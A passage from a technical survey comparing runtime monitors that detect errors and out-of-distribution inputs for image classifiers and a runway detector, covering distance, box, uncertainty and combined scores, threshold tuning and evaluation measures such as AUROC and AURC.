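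The bell curves may not fit the features, and the better choice of covariance matrix depends on the network. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares a single matrix shared by all classes with a separate one for each class, using the part of the features that remains after removing the directions of greatest variation. Separate matrices detected errors better for ViT-B/16, with an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.728, but worse for ConvNeXt-B, whose features take extreme values more often, with 0.746 against 0.766.

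The score can also miss errors even if the curves fit perfectly. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, and the cat's features lie near the average for dogs, the distance is small. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version with a single mean for all classes detected OOD inputs almost as well as the original, and concluded that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence. This may be useful for recognising unfamiliar images, but it suggests that the score carries little information about whether the classifier chose the right class.

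A nearest-neighbour score avoids assuming any particular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data:

d_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖, where z(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Here z_(k) is the scaled feature vector of that neighbour, and the monitor rejects inputs whose d_k exceeds a limit. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets this limit by computing the same distance for each of n reference inputs, sorting the distances and taking the one at position n(1 − α). With 50,000 reference images and α = 5%, the limit is the 47,500th distance.

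The score can fail where two classes meet. If the training data contain many cats and dogs with similar features, a new image in that region has close neighbours of both kinds, so its distance to the training data is small even though the classifier is quite likely to get it wrong.

### Boxes around stored features

*Outside the Box*, by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), replaces distances with ranges. For each class, the monitor stores the lowest value l_i and highest value u_i of every feature i among the correctly classified training inputs. It accepts a prediction if the new input satisfies

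l_i ≤ φ_i(x) ≤ u_i for every feature i

using the ranges for the class that f predicted. With two features the ranges form a rectangle, and with more they form a box in higher dimensions. The monitor needs no separate threshold, since an input is either inside the box or outside it.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, work through an example with two features and five points. Suppose the points are five correctly classified cats:

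(0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2)

The first feature ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0, so the box has an area of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Much of it is empty because three cats lie near the upper left corner and two near the lower right. Henzinger and colleagues therefore cluster the points first and draw a box around each cluster. Here, one box covers 0.1 to 0.2 on the first feature and 0.5 to 1.0 on the second, and the other covers 0.6 to 1.0 on the first and 0.2 to 0.3 on the second. Together they have an area of 0.09, an eighth of the single box.

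| Features of a new input classified as "cat" | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7) | accept | accept |
| (0.8, 0.25) | accept | accept |
| (0.8, 0.8) | accept | reject |
| (0.3, 0.1) | reject | reject |

Clustering makes the monitor stricter. The point (0.8, 0.8) lies inside the single box but far from every stored cat, so there is little evidence that the network processed this input in its usual way. If the input is a cat after all, the two-box monitor raises a false alarm.

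False alarms are more likely with many features, because the monitor rejects an input if even one value is outside its range. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. If the network classifies all of them correctly, the chance that a new cat sets a new minimum or maximum for a given feature is about 2 in 5,001. If 512 features varied independently, about 18% of new cats would fall outside the box. Real features are correlated, so the true share should be lower. Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging the boxes if correct inputs often fall just outside them.

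A box can also contain inputs that the network misclassifies. Henzinger and colleagues assume that inputs of the same class have similar features near the end of the network and that inputs of different classes do not. Where this assumption fails, the features of a misclassified dog may fall at (0.15, 0.7), among those of the cats, and the monitor accepts it.

Wu and colleagues try to catch some of these errors by drawing boxes around wrong predictions as well. Suppose that f labelled two dogs in the training set as cats, and their features are (0.15, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). The box for wrong answers covers 0.15 to 0.3 on the first feature and 0.6 to 0.9 on the second. A new input at (0.12, 0.7) lies only in a box of correct cats, so the monitor accepts it. One at (0.25, 0.7) lies only in the box of errors, so the monitor rejects it. One at (0.18, 0.7) lies in both, so the monitor marks it as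 uncertain. Frequent overlaps mean that either the boxes are too large or the features do not separate right answers from wrong ones. The method needs enough errors to draw useful boxes, but accurate networks make few on their training data.

### Leaving out misclassified training inputs

Researchers usually fitted the monitor to all the training data before Guérin and colleagues argued that the training images a network misclassifies should not count as examples of inputs it can handle. Their ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they projected the features of four classes onto two dimensions, many of the misclassified images lay far from the rest of their class.

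Even one such image can greatly enlarge a box if the monitor sets its bounds from minimums and maximums. In the example with two boxes, the first group's box has an area of 0.05. If a sixth cat, which f misclassified, joins that group with features (0.6, 0.9), the box stretches to cover 0.1 to 0.6 in the first feature, and its area rises fivefold to 0.25.

Guérin and colleagues tested the effect on a box monitor without clustering, in the 54 scenarios they had used to compare OOD and error detection.

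| Data used to fit the boxes | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The improvement in recall was highly significant (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹), but this is less impressive because recall could not have fallen. Removing points can shrink a box but never enlarge it, so the new monitor rejects everything the old one rejected and perhaps more.

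Precision is the more informative result, because it could have dropped sharply if most of the extra rejections had been false alarms. Mean precision was unchanged to two decimal places, although the statistical test found a small, consistent loss (p = 0.0016). If these averages held in a single scenario with 100 errors, the monitor would reject about three more predictions, two of which would be real errors. Guérin and colleagues write that the monitor detects more errors without discarding additional valid predictions. This slightly overstates the result, but catching two more errors for one extra false alarm is a good trade in most safety-critical systems.

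Henzinger and colleagues had already left out misclassified inputs because doing so seemed to reduce missed detections, though they did not consider it crucial for detecting novelties. Guérin and colleagues expect the same step to help engineers choose thresholds for other monitors, but they tested it only on box-based monitors.

### Uncertainty and consistency

Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that use features or confidence from two further families. One estimates uncertainty by obtaining several predictions for the same input. In an ensemble, developers train M networks on the same task and average their probabilities:

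p̄(x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(x)

The monitor can reject inputs for which the highest averaged probability is low, or inputs on which the networks disagree. A common measure of disagreement is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an image shows a cat rather than a dog as 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.15. The average is 0.62 and the disagreement is 0.45 bits. If all five had given 0.62, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

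The networks' average confidence often detects errors better than their disagreement does. If all five networks give a blurred photograph a 62% chance of showing a cat, and that probability is accurate, the answer "cat" is wrong 38% of the time, yet a monitor based only on disagreement would accept it. Both scores fail when all the networks confidently make the same mistake, which happens often because models trained on similar data share many of their errors.

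Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. If engineers keep it on after training and run the same image several times, they get several predictions to average or compare. This avoids training more networks, but every prediction still takes several runs. All the runs use the same weights, so they probably share even more errors than separately trained networks do.

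The other family checks whether predictions are consistent with one another or with known facts about the object. A runway detector processes a stream of images, so a monitor can compare the box B_t in the current image with the box B_{t−1} in the previous one, and with the proportions a runway should have:

accept if overlap(B_t, B_{t−1}) ≥ τ and a ≤ width/height ≤ b

Suppose the detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 20 high, then draws a box of the same size 60 pixels to the left in the next image. The boxes share 800 pixels and together cover 3,200, an overlap of 25%. In a steady approach, the runway cannot move that far in a fraction of a second, so at least one box is wrong, though the check does not show which.

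A detector that mistakes a straight road for the runway in every image would pass this test, and the box around the road might have plausible proportions too. These checks also require someone who knows the application to decide how far and how fast a box may move. But they use information that is not in the features of a single image, so they can catch some errors that a monitor based on those features cannot.

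### Training a second network to predict errors

A trained error predictor learns from both the classifier's mistakes and its correct answers. The 2019 paper *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* introduced one called ConfidNet, which is based on the true class probability, the probability that f gives to the correct class. If f assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for frog, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.70 but the true class probability is 0.25.

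With K classes, f is always right when the true class probability is above 1/2, because no other class can have a higher probability. It is always wrong when that probability is below 1/K, because some other class must then have more than 1/K. Between these limits, f may be right or wrong.

The true class probability would therefore be a much better score than MSP, but computing it requires the label. ConfidNet estimates it instead. Developers take labelled images, compute the true class probability p_y(x) of each, and train a small network to produce a number ĉ(x) between 0 and 1 that minimises the average of

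(ĉ(x) − p_y(x))²

The small network uses features from the classifier. When developers adjust the layers that produce those features, they work on a copy so that f's answers stay the same. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later account of the method, reports that making the small network deeper did not improve its estimates.

ConfidNet needs errors to learn from, and a classifier makes few on its own training data. If f gets all but 127 of 50,000 images right, a network that always outputs a number close to 1 will fit the training data well. Developers can find more errors in labelled images that f has not seen, but they then need further labelled images to test the error predictor. It may also do badly on kinds of error that were absent from its training data, such as those caused by a new camera.

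### Combining confidence with features

CANARY, the monitor of Shin and Kim, combines MSP with a nearest-neighbour distance. Its design starts from a limitation of MSP, which reduces all the features to a single number. If an input's features change by a small amount δ, the MSP changes by approximately

g · δ

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the MSP rises fastest. The change is zero for any δ at right angles to g. A walker on a hillside is in a similar position, since one direction leads straight uphill and a step at right angles to it keeps the walker at about the same height. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so there is one direction in which the MSP changes and there are 767 independent directions in which, for small steps, it does not.

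For example, suppose a classifier has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and its logits are φ₁ for cat and −φ₁ for dog. Since φ₂ has no effect on the logits, images with features (2, 0) and (2, 9) both have an MSP of 98%. If φ₂ is close to 0 for every cat in the training data, the second image is clearly abnormal, but the MSP does not reflect this.

The limitation is local because g points in a different direction for each input and larger steps can change the MSP. It also applies to any single smooth score computed from the features, including CANARY's own. The argument therefore shows only that a second score could add information to MSP, and Shin and Kim used experiments to find out which scores do.

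They found that the MSP already contains much of what feature distances measure. Comparing an input only with training data from its predicted class, rather than with all the training data, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the MSP. They still compare within the predicted class because comparisons with all classes could be misleading on unusual photographs.

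CANARY works as follows:

1. **Correct inputs.** Run the classifier on its training images and keep the features of those it gets right.
2. **Residual.** Find the mean μ of these features and their 512 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Remove the components from each feature vector to leave the residual r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ), where the columns of V are the 512 directions. ViT-B/16 then has 256 dimensions left.
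3. **Distance within a class.** For a new image, measure the distance d(x) from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the stored images of the class that f predicted.
4. **Calibration.** Convert d(x) into s_r(x), the share of correctly classified validation images whose distance is greater than d(x). Convert the MSP to a share s_m(x) on the same scale, where a low value again means that the input is unusual.
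5. **Fusion.** Combine the two shares as S(x) = w ln s_m(x) + (1 − w) ln s_r(x), and treat inputs with a low S as suspect.

The weight w is the only quantity that Shin and Kim tune separately for each classifier. They split ordinary validation images in half, find the weight with the highest AUROC on one half and check it on the other. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results. The weight was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose MSP predicts its errors less well.

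Raising the weight w reduces the effect of an unusual residual. For example, suppose two images both have s_m = 0.60. The first has a typical residual, with s_r = 0.50. The second has s_r = 0.01, because only 1% of correct validation images have a greater distance. With w = 0.70, CANARY treats the second image like one with a typical residual and an s_m of 0.11. With w = 0.95, the equivalent s_m is 0.49.

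The second step, removing components, affects the score less than the argument for it implies. When Shin and Kim removed between none and 90% of the components, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. They explain that the MSP already contains the information in the removed components. Removing them does save storage. The stored residuals for ImageNet take about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring an image adds about 50 microseconds.

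In Shin and Kim's tests, the combined score almost always did at least as well as MSP alone. But they acknowledge that it cannot catch a confident error on an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. Neither the MSP nor the residual distinguishes such an error from a correct prediction.

### Checking for the features of a runway

Valentin and colleagues define "out-of-model-scope" by whether specific features that the network needs are present, and their landing monitor checks for those features. Their vision transformer divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so they look for directions in the 384-dimensional space that do.

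They use an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 directions, or atoms, such that a weighted sum of at most eight of them closely approximates each patch:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight nonzero weights

Here z is the description of a patch, the d's are the atoms and the x's are their weights. The approximation preserves more than 90% of the variation between patches. Some atoms respond to runway edges, threshold markings or the horizon, and others to the colours or textures of a particular image source.

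For each image, the monitor averages the patches, giving more weight to those the network relied on to locate the runway's corners. It then approximates this average with eight atoms and records only whether each atom is present (a_j = 1) or absent (a_j = 0). The estimated probability that the image is in scope is

p(x) = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Valentin and colleagues require b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore leans towards rejection by default, and each atom it finds can only make acceptance more likely. Suppose b = −3 and the weights for edges, threshold markings and the horizon are 2, 1.5 and 1. Then p(x) is 5% when none of the three atoms is present, 62% with edges and markings, and 82% with all three.

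They fitted the weights to the crops described earlier, some with the runway and some without its corners. A penalty on large weights set most of them to zero, leaving 34 of the 512 atoms. With these 34, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this artificial dataset. About 78% of the 34 appeared at similar rates in all four image sources, the criterion Valentin and colleagues use to identify relevant features.

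Unlike the usual procedure, this one never checks whether the network's answers are correct. Because of the restriction on the weights, nothing unexpected in the image can count against a prediction. For example, if glare adds unusual atoms but leaves the runway atoms in place, p(x) stays the same.

Valentin and colleagues' comparison of two versions of the network gives a further reason for caution. They estimated how far each version relied on the atoms that appeared equally in all four sources. The share was 82% for the version that started from pretrained weights and 80% for the one trained from scratch, a difference within the variation between runs. But the mean error on test images was 4.4 pixels for the pretrained version and 7.4 for the other. They conclude that reliance on suitable features cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

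When this monitor rejects an image, an engineer can find out which expected features were missing, whereas a distance score shows only that the features were unusual.

### Rules on readable properties

Some approximations use properties that people can measure and name instead of internal features. Chemists who predict a molecule's behaviour from its structure call the region where a model gives reliable predictions its applicability domain. A simple method approximates this domain by the range of each property in the training data. If a model learned from molecules weighing between 150 and 500 daltons, this method rejects any molecule outside that range. The ranges form a box like those of Henzinger and colleagues, but each side is a limit on a property that chemists understand.

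The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues include rules of this kind. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, for instance that its roll is between −10 and 10 degrees and its pitch is between −8 and 0 degrees. Another measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these values is extreme, judged by a curve fitted to that property's values in the training images. If the limits exclude 1% of training images on each property, together they exclude at most 4%.

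Both sets of rules describe the intended conditions or the training data and don't use the detector's errors, so they may separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. The detector was nearly as accurate on images that broke the position and attitude rules as on images that satisfied them. These rules therefore give almost no information about whether a given box is correct.

Subgroup discovery, which materials scientists have used to describe where their models work, looks for readable rules by using the model's errors. A program tries many combinations of conditions on labelled data and keeps one that covers many inputs and has a low error rate. One way to score a rule is

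quality = share of inputs covered × (overall error rate − error rate among them)

Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 labelled images. The program might compare these rules:

| Accept the prediction if | Images accepted | Errors accepted | Correct predictions rejected | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| distance is below 2 nautical miles | 700 | 98 | 198 | 0.042 |
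| distance is below 2 miles and brightness above 0.3 | 560 | 45 | 285 | 0.067 |
| as above, and roll is within 3 degrees | 300 | 18 | 518 | 0.042 |

The third rule has the highest quality. It lowers the error rate among accepted predictions from 20% to 8%. An engineer would have to confirm this on fresh labelled images, because a program that tries thousands of rules will find some that look good by chance.

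Engineers can check a rule like this in ways they cannot check a distance in 768 dimensions. They can prove that the software applies it correctly and test the detector on images just inside the rule's limits. A crew can work out before the approach when the system is likely to reject predictions, and an expert who knows the detector struggles with wet runways can see that the rule omits them. Dario and colleagues note that monitors based on predefined rules can be verified and certified.

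Simple rules fit D_f poorly. The third rule still accepts 45 errors and rejects 285 correct predictions, because fixed limits on distance and brightness don't cleanly separate a detector's errors from its correct predictions. Adding the condition on roll rejects 27 more errors but also 233 more correct predictions. A program could keep adding conditions and exceptions until the rule matched all 1,000 labelled images, but the rule would be unreadable and might do no better than a simple one on new images.

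## Choosing a threshold and measuring how well monitors work

The same scores can produce very different monitors, depending on the threshold. Dang and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis monitor for a CIFAR-10 ResNet on ordinary images and on images altered by the FGSM attack. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.848. With one threshold, the monitor caught 97% of the network's errors but also rejected 45% of its correct predictions. With another, it caught 61% of the errors and rejected 16% of the correct predictions.

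### Tuning the threshold

The standard way to choose a threshold needs labelled images. An engineer computes the monitor's score for each image, sorts the scores, tries a threshold at every position in the list and keeps the best one. "Best" often means the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An alternative is the g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts.

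The result depends on which labelled images the engineer uses, and nobody knows in advance what the system will face. Dang and colleagues studied this with 24 monitors, made by attaching four kinds of monitor to two networks for each of three datasets. They paired each monitor with nine threats: three sets of novelties, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks. Each threat in turn served as the one the system would meet in use, and they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

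- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

This made 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 thresholds. In 116 cases, or 13%, maximising F1 produced a monitor that rejected every test image.

This can happen when errors greatly outnumber correct predictions in the tuning set, as they may if the set includes many threats. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 800 of 1,000 tuning images. Rejecting every image gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct predictions is far more useful, but its F1 is only 0.86. Its g-mean is 0.8, compared with 0 for rejecting everything.

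Dang and colleagues therefore also tried tuning the threshold with g-mean and with balanced F1, which is F1 after duplicating images from the smaller group to make the two groups closer in size. Thresholds tuned with balanced F1 caught more errors, while those tuned with g-mean rejected fewer correct predictions.

With either measure, the best thresholds came from tuning on ordinary images plus examples of the threat the monitor would later encounter. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse. Once those eight were in the tuning set, including that threat made no significant difference, because its examples were only a small part of the mixture.

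More often, an engineer has no examples of the threat to come. In that case, adding unrelated threats to the tuning set helped when the engineer tuned with balanced F1 but hurt with g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared each tuning set under the measure that suited it, ordinary images alone gave better g-mean scores than ordinary images plus unrelated threats, and F1 did not differ significantly. They recommend tuning on ordinary images with g-mean. Their explanation is that a wide mix of threats spreads out the scores of both errors and correct predictions, so the threshold fits no single threat well. A narrower group of related threats might work better, but they did not test this.

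Papers on OOD detection commonly set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. This fixes the false-alarm rate on the tuning images at 5% without accounting for how many errors the monitor misses. In the same experiments, thresholds tuned with g-mean caught more errors and had better F1 scores than the 95% rule, but they also raised more false alarms.

These findings cast some doubt on published results for monitors. Researchers often tune a monitor on one part of a benchmark and test it on the other, which assumes they know the threat in advance. But an engineer with examples of a threat would normally add them to the classifier's training data.

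### Risk and coverage

Researchers can also compare scores without choosing a threshold. Besides AUROC, they use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions a monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = accepted wrong predictions / accepted predictions

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

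Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and gets two wrong. One score ranks them, from most to least trusted, as right, right, wrong, right, wrong. A perfect score would rank both errors last.

| Predictions accepted | Risk with this score | Risk with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 20% | 13% |

The score's AURC is about 0.20. Even the perfect score has an AURC of 0.13, because accepting all five predictions means accepting both errors. The difference, about 0.07, is the excess AURC, which measures the ranking separately from the classifier's accuracy.

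*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because some monitoring methods change the classifier as well as scoring it, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. A method that made the classifier worse by adding easily spotted errors could have a higher AUROC, but the extra errors would count against it in AURC. On CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet, the trained error predictor, had a better AUROC than the average confidence over repeated runs with dropout. But averaging those runs also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the lower AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073, so a system using it would have accepted fewer wrong answers on average.

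The average includes levels of coverage that no operator would choose. If a hospital needs a system to handle at least 90% of its scans, the risk at 10% coverage is irrelevant. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some applications require measuring risk over a narrower range, or at a single threshold.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

For a monitor whose threshold is already fixed, Dario and colleagues report three quantities, each a share of all images:

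safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / all predictions

residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / all predictions

availability cost = correct predictions rejected / all predictions

The gain plus the hazard equals the model's error rate, and the gain plus the cost equals the share of images the monitor rejects.

At the rates measured in the runway experiment, the detector is wrong on 202 of every 1,000 images. The OMS monitor, which checks the detector's internal features, rejects 40 of these and accepts the other 162. It also rejects 66 of the 798 images that the detector gets right. The safety gain is therefore 4.0 percentage points, the residual hazard 16.2 and the availability cost 6.6. The monitor has a recall of 20% and a precision of 38%.

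Because the three quantities have the same denominator, an engineer can weigh one against another. If accepting a wrong prediction does c times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the monitor is worth having when

c × safety gain > availability cost

For the OMS monitor, this means c must exceed 6.6 / 4.0, or 1.65. For a missed runway error, c is surely higher than that if the aircraft can land by other means.

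The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. The original definitions by Guerin and colleagues are more general and can include effects on the whole system, such as whether a simulated car hits a pedestrian. Dario and colleagues simplified them by judging each image separately. In a real approach, a run of bad boxes may be very dangerous even if one bad box among a hundred good ones may do no harm.

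### Three monitors on the runway detector

The runway experiment also used an ODD monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and an OOD monitor, which checks image properties such as brightness. The table shows results on the unaltered test images as percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain if the same number of rejections were random | Error rate among accepted images |
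|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 | 17.7 |

The three monitors have similar safety gains, but the OMS monitor rejects far fewer inputs. It catches almost twice as many errors as random rejection would, while the other two barely improve on random rejection.

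Using all three monitors instead of OMS alone raises gain by 5.7 points and cost by 24.5 points, so the system rejects about four more correct predictions for each additional error it rejects. The error rate among accepted images hardly changes.

Dario and colleagues note that the gain from combining monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. The three separate gains add up to 12.7 points, and the combined gain is 9.7. Three monitors with the same recalls but statistically independent rejections would have a combined gain of about 10.2. The monitors therefore seem to catch mostly different errors, but monitors that rejected images at random would do the same.

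The researchers also tested the OOD and OMS monitors on the images after adding five kinds of artificial corruption, each at three levels. The results were most extreme for Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of a faulty sensor.

| Noise level | Images the detector gets wrong | Wrong predictions the OMS monitor rejects | Correct predictions the OMS monitor rejects | All images the OOD monitor rejects |
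|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 31.9% | 12% | 17% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 6% | 37% | 100% |
| Heavy | 81.6% | 6% | 46% | 100% |

In heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OMS monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. The OOD monitor caught all of them, but it also rejected the 18.4% of images the detector got right. Rejecting every image is reasonable when the detector is wrong about four times out of five. In light noise, however, the detector was still right on 68% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those too.

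At every noise level, the OMS monitor rejected a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones, so it did worse than chance. This is probably because it examines the features behind each box the detector draws, and has nothing to examine if noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should use an OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal images and leave the finer decisions to the OMS monitor.

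### How monitors compare with plain confidence

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods that several research communities had developed but rarely tested against each other's. The methods included OOD scores, trained error predictors such as ConfidNet, and uncertainty estimates from repeated runs with dropout. The test data included wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue images from new hospitals, animal breeds absent from training, artificial corruptions and entirely new classes.

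No method beat the softmax baseline across this range. The baseline, which was the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from a single run or averaged over runs with dropout, was the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. On ordinary wildlife images, for instance, a convolutional network's average error rate among accepted predictions was 6.2% with MSP and 14.3% with ConfidNet.

Some methods did beat MSP on particular datasets. ConfidNet had a lower AURC on the tissue images, both from familiar hospitals and from new ones. The methods designed for OOD detection beat MSP mainly when the new images looked very different from the training data, and the advantage could be small. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10 objects mixed in, using the Mahalanobis score instead of MSP reduced the average error rate among accepted predictions from 5.3%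 to 4.9%. On unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, the same change raised it from 10.5% to 15.9%.

Rounding can also make MSP look worse than it is. Top-class probabilities of 0.999999999 and 0.999999999999 both round to 1 in the usual 32-bit format, so a monitor can no longer rank them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this affects other research using MSP with vision transformers. A new monitor might seem to beat MSP only because of rounding.

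A new method can also look impressive because the baseline scored unusually low. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trained a detector on frequency patterns in the internal values of a network with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for the detector, against 0.505 for MSP. Jaeger and colleagues measured an MSP AUROC of 0.937 for another CIFAR-10 network of about the same accuracy, so something unusual in Arunan's test probably caused the low baseline.

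The figure of 0.79 also averages three very different results. Starting from different random weights, the detector scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of the three versions was no better than chance. Arunan acknowledges this instability. The paper also reports that the frequency measure behind the method averaged 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, with a spread of about 1 in each group. In a sample of 10,000, that difference is far too large to be chance, but the measure used alone would have an AUROC of roughly 0.54.

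### The size of recent gains

CANARY combines MSP with a distance measured on the part of the features that has little effect on MSP. Shin and Kim tested it on five ImageNet classifiers, each under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of corruption at five levels, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often misclassify (ImageNet-A), and a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). CANARY did at least as well as MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations of classifier and condition by excess AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of MSP.

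The improvements were small. The table gives averages over the 77 conditions for three of the classifiers.

| Classifier | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of CANARY | Reduction in average error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.04 percentage points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.45 percentage points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.95 percentage points |

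The gain for ViT-B/16 means that CANARY correctly ranks about eight more of every 10,000 pairs made up of one error and one correct prediction. The gains tend to be larger for classifiers whose MSP is less reliable on ordinary images. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.42. A developer can therefore use ordinary labelled images alone to estimate roughly how much CANARY will help.

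On CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes had a higher average AUROC than CANARY for both networks tested. But on some ImageNet conditions, that score's AUROC was as much as 0.066 lower than MSP's, and other methods were much less stable. The basic Mahalanobis score averaged 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B but 0.42 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than chance. For an engineer who already uses MSP, CANARY's main attraction is that adding it is unlikely to do harm.

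No combination of scores tested so far works well on the hardest photographs. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, the AUROC was 0.554 for MSP and 0.556 for CANARY. All 385 combinations use images of known ImageNet classes, so they do not show how CANARY handles images of unknown classes.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* does include novelties, and it uses two scores without merging them. The system accepts a prediction only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their own thresholds:

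accept x if s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

The table compares MSP alone as the confidence score with MSP paired with the best OOD score in each case. The figures are average error rates among accepted predictions, counting accepted novel inputs as errors.

| Classifier and novelties | MSP alone | MSP with the best second score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 36.8% | 31.3% |
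| ImageNet, similar images | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, very different images | 9.8% | 7.7% |

A second score helps most when novel inputs look very different from the training data, and much less when they look similar. Handwritten digits, for example, look very different to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. This agrees with what Jaeger and colleagues found for OOD scores used alone.

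The comparison gives the two-score system an advantage because, at each level of coverage, it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test images themselves. The search includes setting the second threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so two scores can never do worse than one. In practice, an engineer has to choose both thresholds beforehand.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers did choose the thresholds beforehand, using CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 images as the novelties. They then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 images with handwritten digits as the novelties. They measured success with a version of F1 that rewards accepting correct predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

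| Score used | Thresholds chosen beforehand | Best thresholds for the new data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score still added 1.1 points to the better single score, but having the wrong thresholds lowered the result by 5.9 points. The best MSP threshold for the two-score system was 0.927 on the first set of novelties and 0.371 on the second. Like the results of Dang and colleagues, this suggests that an engineer may gain more from knowing what inputs the system will face than from a better score.

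### Predicting whether a language model is right

The same measures apply to a language model once someone has decided which answers count as correct. The simplest score is again the model's own confidence. For Khan and T's small model, a score based on its own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.682. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the errors would also reject about a quarter of the correct answers. This would raise accuracy from 49.5% on all questions to only about 59% on accepted answers.

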